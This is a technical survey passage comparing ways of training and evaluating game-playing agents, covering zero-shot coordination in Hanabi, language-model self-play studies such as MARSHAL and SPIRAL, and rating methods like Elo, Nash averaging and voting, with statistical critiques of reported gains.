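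R3D2 trains by plain self-play, yet its cross-play scores were similar to its self-play scores. It also played better with off-belief agents than the self-play and Other-Play agents did. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text handles the colour symmetry implicitly, because swapping colours changes only a few words in the description of a position. However, an agent that read text but chose from a fixed list of moves had lower cross-play scores, so describing positions in text explains only part of the improvement. The experiments used three training runs per method and no human or human-like partners.

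### Do random seeds stand in for different implementations?

Most cross-play results come from running one program several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. But zero-shot coordination is supposed to work between agents built by different people, and two teams following the same description of a method will write different code.

Wolski and colleagues tested how much differences in training setup matter for Other-Play in Yokai. They created 22 versions of a PPO program by varying the network type, the entropy weight and details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of layers. They trained each version with eight seeds, for a total of 176 agents, and dropped the 11 versions whose self-play average was below 5. Among the rest, cross-play averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same version (95 per cent interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between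 different versions (4.75 to 4.94). Other-Play agents therefore cooperated about as well across versions as across seeds, though the test could not rule out a difference of a few tenths of a point.

The test covers one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method. The 22 versions also came from one team that changed settings on purpose, whereas independent teams could misread the description or choose another learning algorithm. Dropping half the versions makes sense for studying coordination between competent agents, but a real partner might come from one of the dropped versions.

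Forkel and colleagues found that in Hanabi, simple networks without memory needed a much higher entropy weight than recurrent ones before separate runs became compatible. Agents trained with different weights cooperated almost perfectly only if both weights were high and close together, so two teams using the high-entropy method would have to agree on roughly what weight to use.

### Language models and coding agents

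Language models already know what the words in a game mean, so they can use labels that zero-shot coordination rules out for other agents. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps, using nine small coordination games and a reduced version of Hanabi. Some models chose each move from a text description, and others wrote a complete policy as a program in one attempt.

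In the pet game, most models risked using the light although the prompt asked them to play well with unfamiliar partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that any code would be arbitrary but still used "on" for cat, and GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog because it seemed the natural warning signal. GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal in about 75 per cent of trials. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so in about 5 per cent, and it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

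The models that wrote programs often sorted the animals and the signals, mainly alphabetically, and paired them in that order, but they disagreed about the order of the signals. Some assumed that "on" comes before "off", although "off" comes first alphabetically, so "on" meant cat. Many others read "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. The alphabetical order of the animals also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

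Most failures in reduced Hanabi also came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Typically, the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card should eventually be played, but the player who gave the hint had not followed that rule.

Hayler and colleagues then added a short shared instruction to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one. Models that chose each move from text now consistently showed Bob the animal. The instruction lowered the failure rate of Grok 4.1 Fast in six of the nine games and of GPT-5.2 in five. But in games where the players had to develop a convention during play, it made them too cautious to do so.

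*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more favourable result later the same month, using newer models and a different procedure. Each model had a description of the rules, no internet access and two hours to write a policy, test it in games against itself and revise it. Every run started from a differently worded prompt and could not see the other runs. The finished program then played without consulting the model.

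In Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory, programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 across separate runs, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play and 4.1 for PPO with high entropy. The Hanabi results were mixed. The table shows two-player scores, with lost games counted as zero. The "convention bot" is Will-Hanabi, which follows the simplest level of the H-group conventions. Some models received a written description of these conventions.

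| Two-player agent | Self-play | Across separate runs | With human-like bots | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, told the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
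| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, told the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid guided by GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy PPO has almost perfect cross-play between its own runs, but it scores worse with the human-like bots than ordinary PPO does. Its runs converge on a way of playing that differs from how people play. High cross-play between runs of one method is therefore a poor predictor of how well its agents will play with people.

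The coding agents' programs play Hanabi worse than the trained networks, but they lose far fewer points when paired with the convention bot, even without a description of its conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with that bot, almost three times as much as off-belief learning, and 20.25 once it had the description. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself.

The hybrid trains a recurrent network by high-entropy PPO, with an added penalty for departing from the moves that a coding agent's program would make. The penalty steers the network towards human conventions, and billions of turns of self-play give it the skill that the program lacks. The hybrid nearly matched the best networks in self-play and scored highest with both kinds of bot.

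Scores with the human-like bots in this table may not be comparable with those from 2025. Off-belief learning scored 19.70 here and 21.04 in the original challenge. The two papers may have used different versions of the bots, since Chirra and colleagues give the bots' self-play score as 23.80, while Dizdarević and colleagues reported 22.55 and 22.97. The papers also averaged over different sets of trained off-belief agents.

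The two November papers differ in both models and method, so it is hard to tell which of these differences explains the better result. Chirra and colleagues found that weaker models scored lower and that repeated testing and revision were essential for consistently high cross-play scores. Hayler and colleagues found no reliable improvement from stronger models when a model chose each move directly. In the pet game, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol showed Bob the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

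Models trained on text about Hanabi also share some conventions before they start playing. When Chirra and colleagues tested the four main models on the simplest H-group conventions, the models scored 83 to 89 per cent for recalling the rules and 42 to 75 per cent for applying them to example positions. Part of their success with unfamiliar partners may therefore come from training on the same material that human players learn from.

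## A language model tested on all four games

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked what a language model can learn by playing games, and whether skill at a very small game carries over to a larger one. They trained Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with four billion parameters, by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a tiny version of Hanabi, then tested it on Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em and a slightly larger version of Hanabi.

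### Why the games come in pairs

Each test game has the same basic structure as one of the training games.

| Structure | Training game | Test game |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive, nothing hidden | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
| Competitive, hidden cards | Kuhn Poker | Leduc Hold'em |
| Cooperative, hidden cards | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi |

Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four both require a player to build a line while blocking the opponent's, but tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions. Leduc adds a public card and a second betting round to Kuhn. Mini Hanabi has two colours, each with three 1s and one 2. Its two players hold three cards each and share three hint tokens and three lives. Simple Hanabi has three colours, five-card hands and eight hint tokens. A model that had only memorised good moves in the training games would gain little on the larger games.

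The researchers trained three specialist models, one for each training game, and a generalist model on all three. On each turn, the model reads the rules, the position and the legal moves as text, reasons at length and names one move. A reply in the wrong format loses the game immediately. Rewards are based on wins and losses in tic-tac-toe and chips in Kuhn Poker. In Hanabi, both players get one point for each card played correctly. Short, correctly formatted replies get a small bonus.

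### Credit for each turn and each role

MARSHAL builds on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train models on mathematics problems. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a whole game counts as one answer, every move in it gets the same advantage, so a good hint and the mistake that followed it receive equal credit.

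Yuan and colleagues instead give each turn credit only for what happens from that turn on. If *r*ⱼ is the reward after a player's turn *j* and the player has *K* turns, then

*R*ₖ = *r*ₖ + *r*ₖ₊₁ + … + *r*_K

*A*ₖ = *R*ₖ − (average of all such sums for players in the same role)

Suppose a Hanabi player has four turns, followed by rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0. The sums of the rewards from each turn onward are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting an average of 0.6 gives advantages of 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. The hint on turn 1 shares the credit for the card played on turn 2, and the last two turns get none. Because the same average is used for every turn, the sums for good moves late in the game can also fall below it, since few points are left to earn. This makes learning noisier but doesn't bias it, because the same amount is subtracted for every move available at that point.

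In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker, players get the result only at the end, so the rewards summed from any turn onward equal the final result, apart from the small extra rewards. Turn-by-turn credit should therefore matter little in those games and most in Hanabi.

Each role also has its own average. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 in self-play and the second player −0.4. A draw is a good result for the second player, but a shared average of 0 would give no credit for it. With separate averages, a draw earns the second player +0.4 and the first player −0.4. Hanabi's players share one score, so their averages are nearly equal and separating them changes little.

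### Removing one change at a time

The next table shows the scores when the researchers removed one change at a time. Each score is an average over both seats, rescaled so that 0 is the worst result observed in the study and 100 is the best possible.

| Specialist and game | Both changes | Whole-game credit | Roles pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe specialist on tic-tac-toe | 53.7 | 49.4 | 57.0 |
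| The same on Connect Four | 22.8 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| Kuhn specialist on Kuhn Poker | 50.8 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| The same on Leduc | 63.0 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| Hanabi specialist on Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| The same on Simple Hanabi | 33.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 |

Pooling the roles hardly affected the Hanabi specialist, as expected. The results for turn-by-turn credit fit the theory less well. Without it, the Hanabi specialist scored only two or three points lower, while the Kuhn specialist's score on Leduc fell by half, although a Kuhn hand gives out its whole reward at the end. Yuan and colleagues attribute the tic-tac-toe specialist's losses to the length of the game, but game length does not explain the poker result. One possible cause is that their whole-game version also divides every advantage by the spread of the results, so removing turn credit changes the size of the training steps. The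 result could also be luck, since the tables give one number per condition and no spread between training runs.

The generalist provides better evidence for turn credit. When the researchers trained it on the same three games with whole-game credit and a separate running average for each role, it scored 1.00 points on Mini Hanabi instead of 2.17. SPIRAL, an earlier project that trained language models only on zero-sum games, used this credit rule. The difference may be larger for the generalist because it was learning three games at once.

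### Three opponents, three questions

Yuan and colleagues used a different kind of opponent for each pair of games, so scores from different pairs are not directly comparable. The table gives the original results, averaged over both seats. The specialist in each row is the one trained on that kind of game.

| Average result per game | Untrained | SPIRAL | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
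| Tic-tac-toe, against 100-simulation search | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Connect Four, against 10-simulation search | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Connect Four, against 100-simulation search | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.92 |
| Kuhn Poker, chips against an equilibrium policy | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Leduc, chips against a near-equilibrium policy | −0.66 | −0.79 | −0.49 | −0.39 |

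The Connect Four test measures how often the model beats a fairly weak opponent, a Monte Carlo tree search whose ten simulations let it try each of the seven columns about once. The generalist scored −0.60, equivalent to winning one game in five if there were no draws. It did no better than SPIRAL's agent, and all the agents lost nearly every game when the search used 100 simulations. These results don't show how far the agents' moves were from perfect, although a solver could have graded each one.

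In the poker games, the test measures only outright mistakes, because an equilibrium opponent does not punish a player who bluffs or calls at the wrong rate. At Kuhn Poker, the generalist lost 0.114 chips a hand when it moved first, about what a player would lose by opening every queen with a bet and making no other mistake. When it moved second, it lost 0.141 chips a hand, where perfect play wins 0.056. Its gain over the untrained model was 0.034 chips a hand moving first and zero moving second, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A player wins or loses one or two chips on every Kuhn hand, so an average over 1,000 hands has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.06.

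The gain at Leduc is larger, about 0.17 chips a hand. If a typical hand moves three or four chips, the standard error of that difference is around 0.1, so the gain is probably real. Yuan and colleagues report an improvement of 28.7 points on their rescaled Leduc score, but their raw results show that this is the lead over SPIRAL's agent, and that the lead over the untrained model is about 16 points.

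### A Hanabi team that never gives a hint

In Hanabi the model plays with a copy of itself, so the score does not measure how well it plays with unfamiliar partners. The paper also gives no reference point for interpreting the score.

In Mini Hanabi, the players start with six of the eight cards in their hands. If the game ends as ordinary Hanabi does, with one last turn each after the deck runs out, they can play or discard only four cards. Most cards are 1s, so a team that never hints and plays a card blindly on every turn will make many successful plays. This team averages 161/70 = 2.3 points over every order of the deck, with lost games scoring zero. Simple Hanabi has 12 cards if each colour again has four, and the players start with ten of them. They can again play only four cards, so they cannot score the six points by which the paper divides its scores. The blind team averages about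 2.5.

| Average points | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 2.02 | 1.79 |
| Kuhn specialist | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker together | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Hanabi specialist | 2.22 | 2.04 |
| Generalist | 2.17 | 2.21 |
| Team that always plays a card and never hints | 2.30 | 2.54 |

No trained model beat the blind team. Training improved the scores, but the models could have improved by playing more cards and finishing replies on time, without using hints any better. Reply length does affect the scores. A tic-tac-toe specialist trained without the reward for short replies lost 20 per cent of its Mini Hanabi games to replies that were too long, up from 10 per cent with the reward, and its average score fell from 2.02 points to 1.53.

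Yuan and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that competitive games alone do not teach cooperation. The agent in that row, trained on both competitive games, did score below the untrained model. However, the specialists trained on only one of those games scored far above the untrained model, and the paper does not explain why combining the games would reverse the effect. Large differences between training runs would explain it.

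### Training against one fixed opponent

To test whether self-play was necessary, Yuan and colleagues trained two agents against fixed opponents. The Kuhn agent, which faced an equilibrium policy, lost every test game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four whether it moved first or second, scored zero in both versions of Hanabi, and lost just over one chip a hand at Leduc. The paper calls this strategic mode collapse. But losing every game, even when moving first against a ten-simulation search, looks more like a model that had stopped giving valid answers in any game but Kuhn. Its general reasoning was mostly intact, as it still solved 94.0 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, against 94.6 per cent for the untrained model.

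The tic-tac-toe agent trained against a 100-simulation search scored higher against that opponent than any other agent in the study, averaging +0.30 compared with +0.07 for the self-play specialist. On Connect Four it scored −0.74, worse than the untrained model. The researchers say it had overfitted to its opponent.

Yet this same agent did best when the models answered mathematics and science questions on their own. It averaged 65.9 per cent over seven sets of questions, against 63.5 for the self-play specialist, 62.8 for the generalist and 60.7 for the untrained model. This suggests that the gains did not come from general strategic skill, since the agent with the narrowest skill gained the most.

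### SPIRAL and the claim that games teach reasoning

The idea that self-play on games improves answers to unrelated questions comes mainly from SPIRAL. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and every turn receives the same credit. The training subtracts a running average for each game and role:

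*b* ← 0.95 × *b* + 0.05 × *R*, and advantage = *R* − *b*

Without these separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on mathematics questions fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

With them, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which has not been trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight benchmarks. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7 per cent. The result is statistically solid because Liu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, getting 44.5 ± 0.5, and averaged the small competition tests over 32 attempts.

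The gains were much smaller for models that already knew how to answer questions: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. Much of the ten-point gain may therefore come from learning to reason step by step before answering, which many kinds of training can teach. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions, while calculations of expected value appeared in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. This overlap does not show that the model learned these habits from the games.

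SPIRAL's results on fixed opponents also conflict with MARSHAL's. In SPIRAL, agents trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed Mistral or Gemini model averaged 29.6 and 33.4 per cent respectively on the benchmarks, below the untrained model's 34.0. Self-play on Kuhn alone reached 43.4. The two projects differ in the starting model, the game and the opponent, so it isn't clear which of these reversed the result.

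### Three questions out of thirty

To test MARSHAL's claim about teams of models, Yuan and colleagues put the trained model into two existing systems. In MAD (Multi-Agent Debate), copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. In AutoGen, copies work on the answer together. The generalist raised the average over seven benchmarks from 72.5 to 76.0 per cent in MAD and from 79.1 to 82.2 per cent in AutoGen. The largest gain on any one benchmark was ten points, in AutoGen on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

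That AIME test has 30 questions, so the gain is from 17 correct answers to 20. For a success rate *p*, the standard error over 30 questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / 30)

which is about 9 points for both models. The standard error of the difference is about 12.5 points, larger than the gain itself.

Both models answered the same questions, so the comparison is more precise than this formula allows. Even so, at best the trained model kept all 17 correct answers and added three. If the two models were equally good, three changes would all go the same way one time in four. Bringing that chance below one in twenty would take six gains and no losses.

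The other gains are uncertain too. In MAD, the generalist gained 7.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. This is 15 more correct answers out of 198, and the standard error is about 5 points. The seven-benchmark average rose by 3.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. The error is this large because the two smallest tests, with 30 and 40 questions, count as much as the large ones. Neither standard error includes variation between training runs.

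The gains recur, which is the best argument that they are real. Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, which is twice as large, and the average rose by 2.6 points in MAD and 3.9 in AutoGen. All four averages rose by similar amounts, although they come from the same questions. When the 4-billion-parameter generalist worked alone, its average rose by two points, but its AIME score fell by one question and its GPQA-Diamond score by nine.

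The evidence about what each game teaches is weaker. The paper says that competitive training helps most in debate (MAD) and cooperative training most in AutoGen, but the Kuhn and Hanabi specialists both averaged 81.5 in AutoGen. Leaving Hanabi out of the generalist's training lowered its AutoGen average by 1.8 points, which is within the error. The detailed benchmark tables for the ablated agents also appear to be swapped between the two systems. If they are, the agent trained against a fixed tic-tac-toe opponent matched the self-play specialist in MAD, at 75.0 each, and trailed it by 1.7 points in AutoGen.

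### Later tests of game training

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, ran SPIRAL's published code on the same base model while testing their own method, and got smaller gains. After training, the model still got three of 30 questions right on AIME 2024, and its score on AMC 2023, another competition, fell from 20 out of 40 to 18. Its average over SPIRAL's eight benchmarks rose by about 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original study. Their training took about 30 GPU-hours, against roughly 200 on newer chips in the original, which may account for part of the gap. The scoring also differed. The untrained model got 50 per cent on AMC 2023 in this study and 42 per cent in SPIRAL's, which averaged many attempts.

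*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared games with other training material. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced the same amount of reasoning text from each kind of material for smaller models to imitate. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.5 per cent on 13 benchmarks. Imitating play in SPIRAL's three games raised this to 60.6, and imitating solutions to logic puzzles, tracking problems and competition mathematics raised it to 60.8. The games therefore did about as well as ordinary reasoning problems. Games have the advantage that their rules determine the reward, so nobody has to write an answer key.

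After this imitation stage, self-play on the three games added 1.9 points for that model and between 0.2 and 1.1 for three others. Training on a wider variety of games helped more, raising the average from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23 for the same amount of training text. Most of the 23 were written by a language model and checked by a program.

Neither study retrained MARSHAL. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026), which also trains Qwen3-4B on two-player games, includes MARSHAL and SPIRAL among its baselines, but comparing finished agents cannot show whether repeating MARSHAL's training would produce the same gains.

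## Comparing agents across the four games

Scores in the four games come in different units, and a good score means something different in each.

| Game | Unit of score | Best available measure | What a good score proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn Poker | Chips per hand | Exact exploitability | No opponent can win much from the agent | Winnings from weak players, and play in games too large to store in a table |
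| Leduc Hold'em | Chips or milli-big-blinds per hand | Exact exploitability | The same, with a public card and a second betting round | The same |
| Hanabi | Points, 0 to 25 | Average score in self-play and with separately trained partners | The agent cooperates well with the partners in the test | Partners with other conventions, including many people |
| Connect Four | Win, draw or loss | Regret and error rate against a solver | The agent rarely throws away a won or drawn position | Anything that involves hidden cards, bluffing or signals |

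A researcher who wants to know which of two agents is better overall has to combine these measures somehow.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The usual method rescales each score between a floor and a ceiling, then averages the results over the games:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented example, agents X and Y move first at Kuhn Poker against an equilibrium policy. X averages −0.10 chips a hand and Y averages −0.20. At Connect Four, against a fixed opponent, X averages 0.00 and Y averages 0.65. Each game's results are then rescaled so that a chosen floor scores 0 and the best possible result scores 1. The best possible result is −1/18 at Kuhn Poker and 1 at Connect Four. With a floor of −1 at Connect Four, X scores 0.50 there and Y scores 0.825. Which agent scores higher overall depends on the floor chosen for Kuhn Poker.

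| Kuhn floor | X at Kuhn | Y at Kuhn | X's average over both games | Y's average over both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30, the worst agent in the study | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| −4/9, after a weaker agent joins the study | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| −1/6, a player that moves at random | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

X leads Y overall when the floor of the Kuhn Poker scale, set by the weakest agent, is −0.30 chips. Adding a weaker agent lowers the floor and stretches the scale, so X's lead of 0.10 chips shrinks from 0.41 to 0.26 on that scale. Y's lead at Connect Four stays at 0.325, so Y moves ahead overall once the floor falls below about −0.36, even though neither agent plays differently.

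Yuan and colleagues used the worst result in their own study as the floor when they rescaled MARSHAL's scores, so their normalised scores depend on which agents they tested. A floor that doesn't depend on the entrants is better, and Kuhn Poker has one, because the worst any first player can do against the equilibrium policy is −4/9 on average. A player gets that result by calling with the jack, betting the queen, and checking and then folding the king. Fixing the floor in advance stops later entrants from changing the ranking, but the choice of floor still affects who comes first. The last row of the table also uses a fixed floor, and it puts X far ahead.

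*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which presents a large collection of multi-agent test environments, includes two examples of how normalised scores can mislead. It rescales scores between a rough lower bound, from an agent that acts at random, and a rough upper bound, from an agent trained directly on the test. In the Coins environment, the random agent's score was a large negative number, far below the others, so all the learning methods got high normalised scores although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of its competent partners' way.

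Averaging scores across games also gives each game a weight, even if no one chose the weights. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) warns that several slight variants of one environment can outweigh a single different one. A plain average over these four games gives poker half the weight, even though Kuhn and Leduc test much the same ability.

Averaging scores across games can also hide how much an agent's ranking changes from game to game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports large tournaments between language models from early 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and eighth of ten at two-player poker, while GPT-5.2 came fourth at chess and first at poker. The paper gives a separate measure for each game and leaves a combined rating to future work, which seems right for now.

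### Elo ratings and the second scissors

Rating systems avoid rescaling by using only the results of matches. In Elo, which was designed for chess, each agent has a rating *r*, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one agent beats the other:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

An Elo rating lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64 per cent. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected.

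Suppose one agent always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, and each meets the others equally often. Each wins half its matches, so all three get the same Elo rating. Elo then gives both players a 50 per cent chance in every match, although every result is certain. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) use this case in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* to show that Elo has no predictive power when agents beat each other in a cycle.

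Now a second scissors player joins. Rock beats two of its three opponents and paper beats one. Each scissors player beats paper, loses to rock and draws with the other. Elo ratings are set so that every agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which puts rock 92 points above scissors and paper 92 points below. These ratings imply that rock has a 74 per cent chance of beating paper, although it always loses that match. Adding more scissors players would raise rock's rating further.

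Cycles can also occur among real game-playing programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the Go program Zen with two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network and one with a policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70 per cent of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60 per cent. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which gives each agent a few extra numbers to describe cycles, predicted all three favourites correctly.

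Duplicate agents cause errors in Elo ratings even when the results contain no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55 per cent of games, B beats C in 52 per cent and A beats C in 90 per cent. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo estimates A's chance of beating C at about 63 per cent. Researchers often enter near-copies, such as several checkpoints from one training run or several models from one family.

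Average winnings also depend on which opponents an agent faces. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested six language models at eight-player poker tables and filled the other two seats with crude programs, one that always went all-in and one that always folded when it could. All six models made a profit, and the all-in program's losses equalled about 99 per cent of their combined profit. In *Game Arena*, Grok 4 had the third-highest average winnings but came out ahead in only three of its nine pairings. Much of its total came from large wins over weak opponents, so it could have ranked lower against a different set of opponents.

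Rating systems like Elo don't fit Hanabi, because its players win or lose together. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Elo is defined only for symmetric two-player zero-sum games, and proposes a rating for general games that adding copies of an agent does not distort.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that duplicate agents would not affect the ratings. Two imaginary players each pick an agent, and the payoff is the log-odds that the first player's agent beats the second's. The method finds the equilibrium of this game, a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the probability most evenly. An agent's rating is its average payoff against that mixture.

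In the equilibrium mixture for rock, paper and scissors, each agent has a weight of one third. If a second scissors agent is added, the two scissors agents get one sixth each, and all four agents are still rated 0. If wins were 99 per cent likely instead of certain, a plain average of the log-odds would rate rock at +1.15 and paper at −1.15 among the same four agents.

However, a small change in results can make the ratings jump. Suppose A beats B in 82 per cent of games, B beats C in 82 per cent, and A and C are almost exactly even. If C has a tiny edge over A, the three agents form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If A has the tiny edge, A beats both other agents and takes all the weight in the mixture, and B's rating drops to −1.5, although B's own results are the same. A handful of games between A and C could be enough to change B's rating this much.

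Nash averaging can also rate agents on a set of tasks, with an opponent who picks the tasks. This version needs scores on a common scale, so it has the same rescaling problem. Lanctot and colleagues tried it on eight agents that had played 54 Atari games. On raw scores, it would have put all its weight on a skiing game, whose scores are large negative numbers. After rescaling, it put weight on only four games. When they added a random agent and a human player, it again put weight on four games, but only one was among the original four.

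On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, Balduzzi and colleagues' method put 86.5 per cent of the weight on the only task that GPT-4 had not won, so GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with the weights.

### Letting each game vote

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each game as a voter who ranks the agents. A game's ranking needs no common scale, since chips are compared only with chips and points only with points. The voting rules have known properties, and the researchers consider three of them especially relevant:

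- Condorcet consistency: if one agent beats every other in a majority of pairwise comparisons, it wins.
- Clone consistency: adding near-copies of an agent doesn't change the result.
- Population consistency: if two separate sets of games pick the same winner, the combined set picks it too.

No rule that always returns a definite winner or tie can have both the first and the last property. Maximal lotteries, the rule that Lanctot and colleagues favour, has all three because it returns probabilities. Suppose Kuhn Poker ranks three agents A, B, C, Hanabi ranks them B, C, A, and Connect Four ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two games out of three. Maximal lotteries gives each agent in this cycle a probability of one third, so it favours none of them.

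Some evidence suggests that voting also predicts well. On 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, several voting rules predicted the finishing order in unseen games better than Elo did.

The main drawback of combining rankings by vote is that they ignore margins. A lead of 0.001 chips at Kuhn Poker counts as much as a lead of 0.65 at Connect Four, so a game where the agents differ only by luck still gets a full vote. Duplicated games also affect the result, since including both Kuhn and Leduc gives poker two of the four votes. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that voting methods protect against copied agents but not against copied prompts, and considers this inadequate for public leaderboards. Lanctot and colleagues see the effect of copied prompts as a useful way for the evaluator to weight the tasks.

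Agents X and Y each win one game, so a vote ends in a tie. Nash averaging also gives a tie, whichever of the three floors is used. A tie is reasonable with only two games, and the lead in the table of averages came from the choice of floor.

### How many games a comparison needs

Luck limits all of these methods. If results vary from game to game with a standard deviation *s*, then after *n* independent games the 95 per cent margin of error is

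1.96 × *s* / √*n*

Most Kuhn Poker hands win or lose one chip, and those with a called bet win or lose two, so the standard deviation is about 1.2 chips per hand under equilibrium play. After 1,000 hands, the 95% margin of error on the average result is 1.96 × 1.2 / 31.6 = 0.07 chips per hand. The first player's expected result is −0.056 chips per hand, which is smaller than that margin, so 1,000 hands are too few to show whether the first player is at a disadvantage.

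| Game | Standard deviation per game | Margin after 1,000 games | Games for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn Poker | 1.2 chips | 0.07 | 55,000 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 3.5 chips | 0.22 | 470,000 |
| Connect Four | At most 1 | 0.06 | 38,000 |
| Hanabi, strong two-player team | 0.6 points | 0.04 | 14,000 |

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports the Leduc figure, measured over 100,000 games between equilibrium players. The Hanabi figure holds only for teams that almost always score 24 or 25. A team that scores 20 in half its games and 0 in the other half, by losing all its lives, has a standard deviation of 10 points and a margin of 0.6 points after 1,000 games.

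Comparing two agents takes more games than scoring one, because both scores are uncertain. If X and Y each play 1,000 hands of Kuhn Poker, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.105 chips, slightly more than X's lead. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 chips would require about 2,300 hands each, and a difference ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many.

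Playing this many hands is easy with small networks but expensive with language models. In *Poker Arena*, seven models shared a table for only 1,000 hands, divided into 50 sessions. The winner, Claude Opus 4.6, gained about 315 chips a session with a margin of error of about 200, so it probably played better than break-even. Grok 4 came second, gaining 74 chips a session with a margin of error of 126. Its second place means little because the result is also compatible with losing chips on average.

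### Taking the luck out of the cards

Much of the variation in poker results comes from the deal, and a program can subtract that part. In Kuhn Poker, the average result of each deal under equilibrium play is known. The table uses the equilibrium in which player one never opens with a bet. The correction added to player one's result is the game value, −1/18, minus the deal's average.

| Player one's card | Player two's card | Player one's average result | Correction |
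|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | +0.94 |
| Jack | King | −1 | +0.94 |
| Queen | Jack | +0.67 | −0.72 |
| Queen | King | −1.33 | +1.28 |
| King | Jack | +1.33 | −1.39 |
| King | Queen | +1 | −1.06 |

If player one wins 2 chips with a king against a jack, the program subtracts a correction of 1.39 and records 0.61, because most of the win came from the cards. The six deals are equally likely and their corrections add up to zero, so the corrections don't change either player's average result, however the players behave. Under equilibrium play they cut the standard deviation from about 1.2 to 0.47, so the same precision takes about a sixth as many hands.

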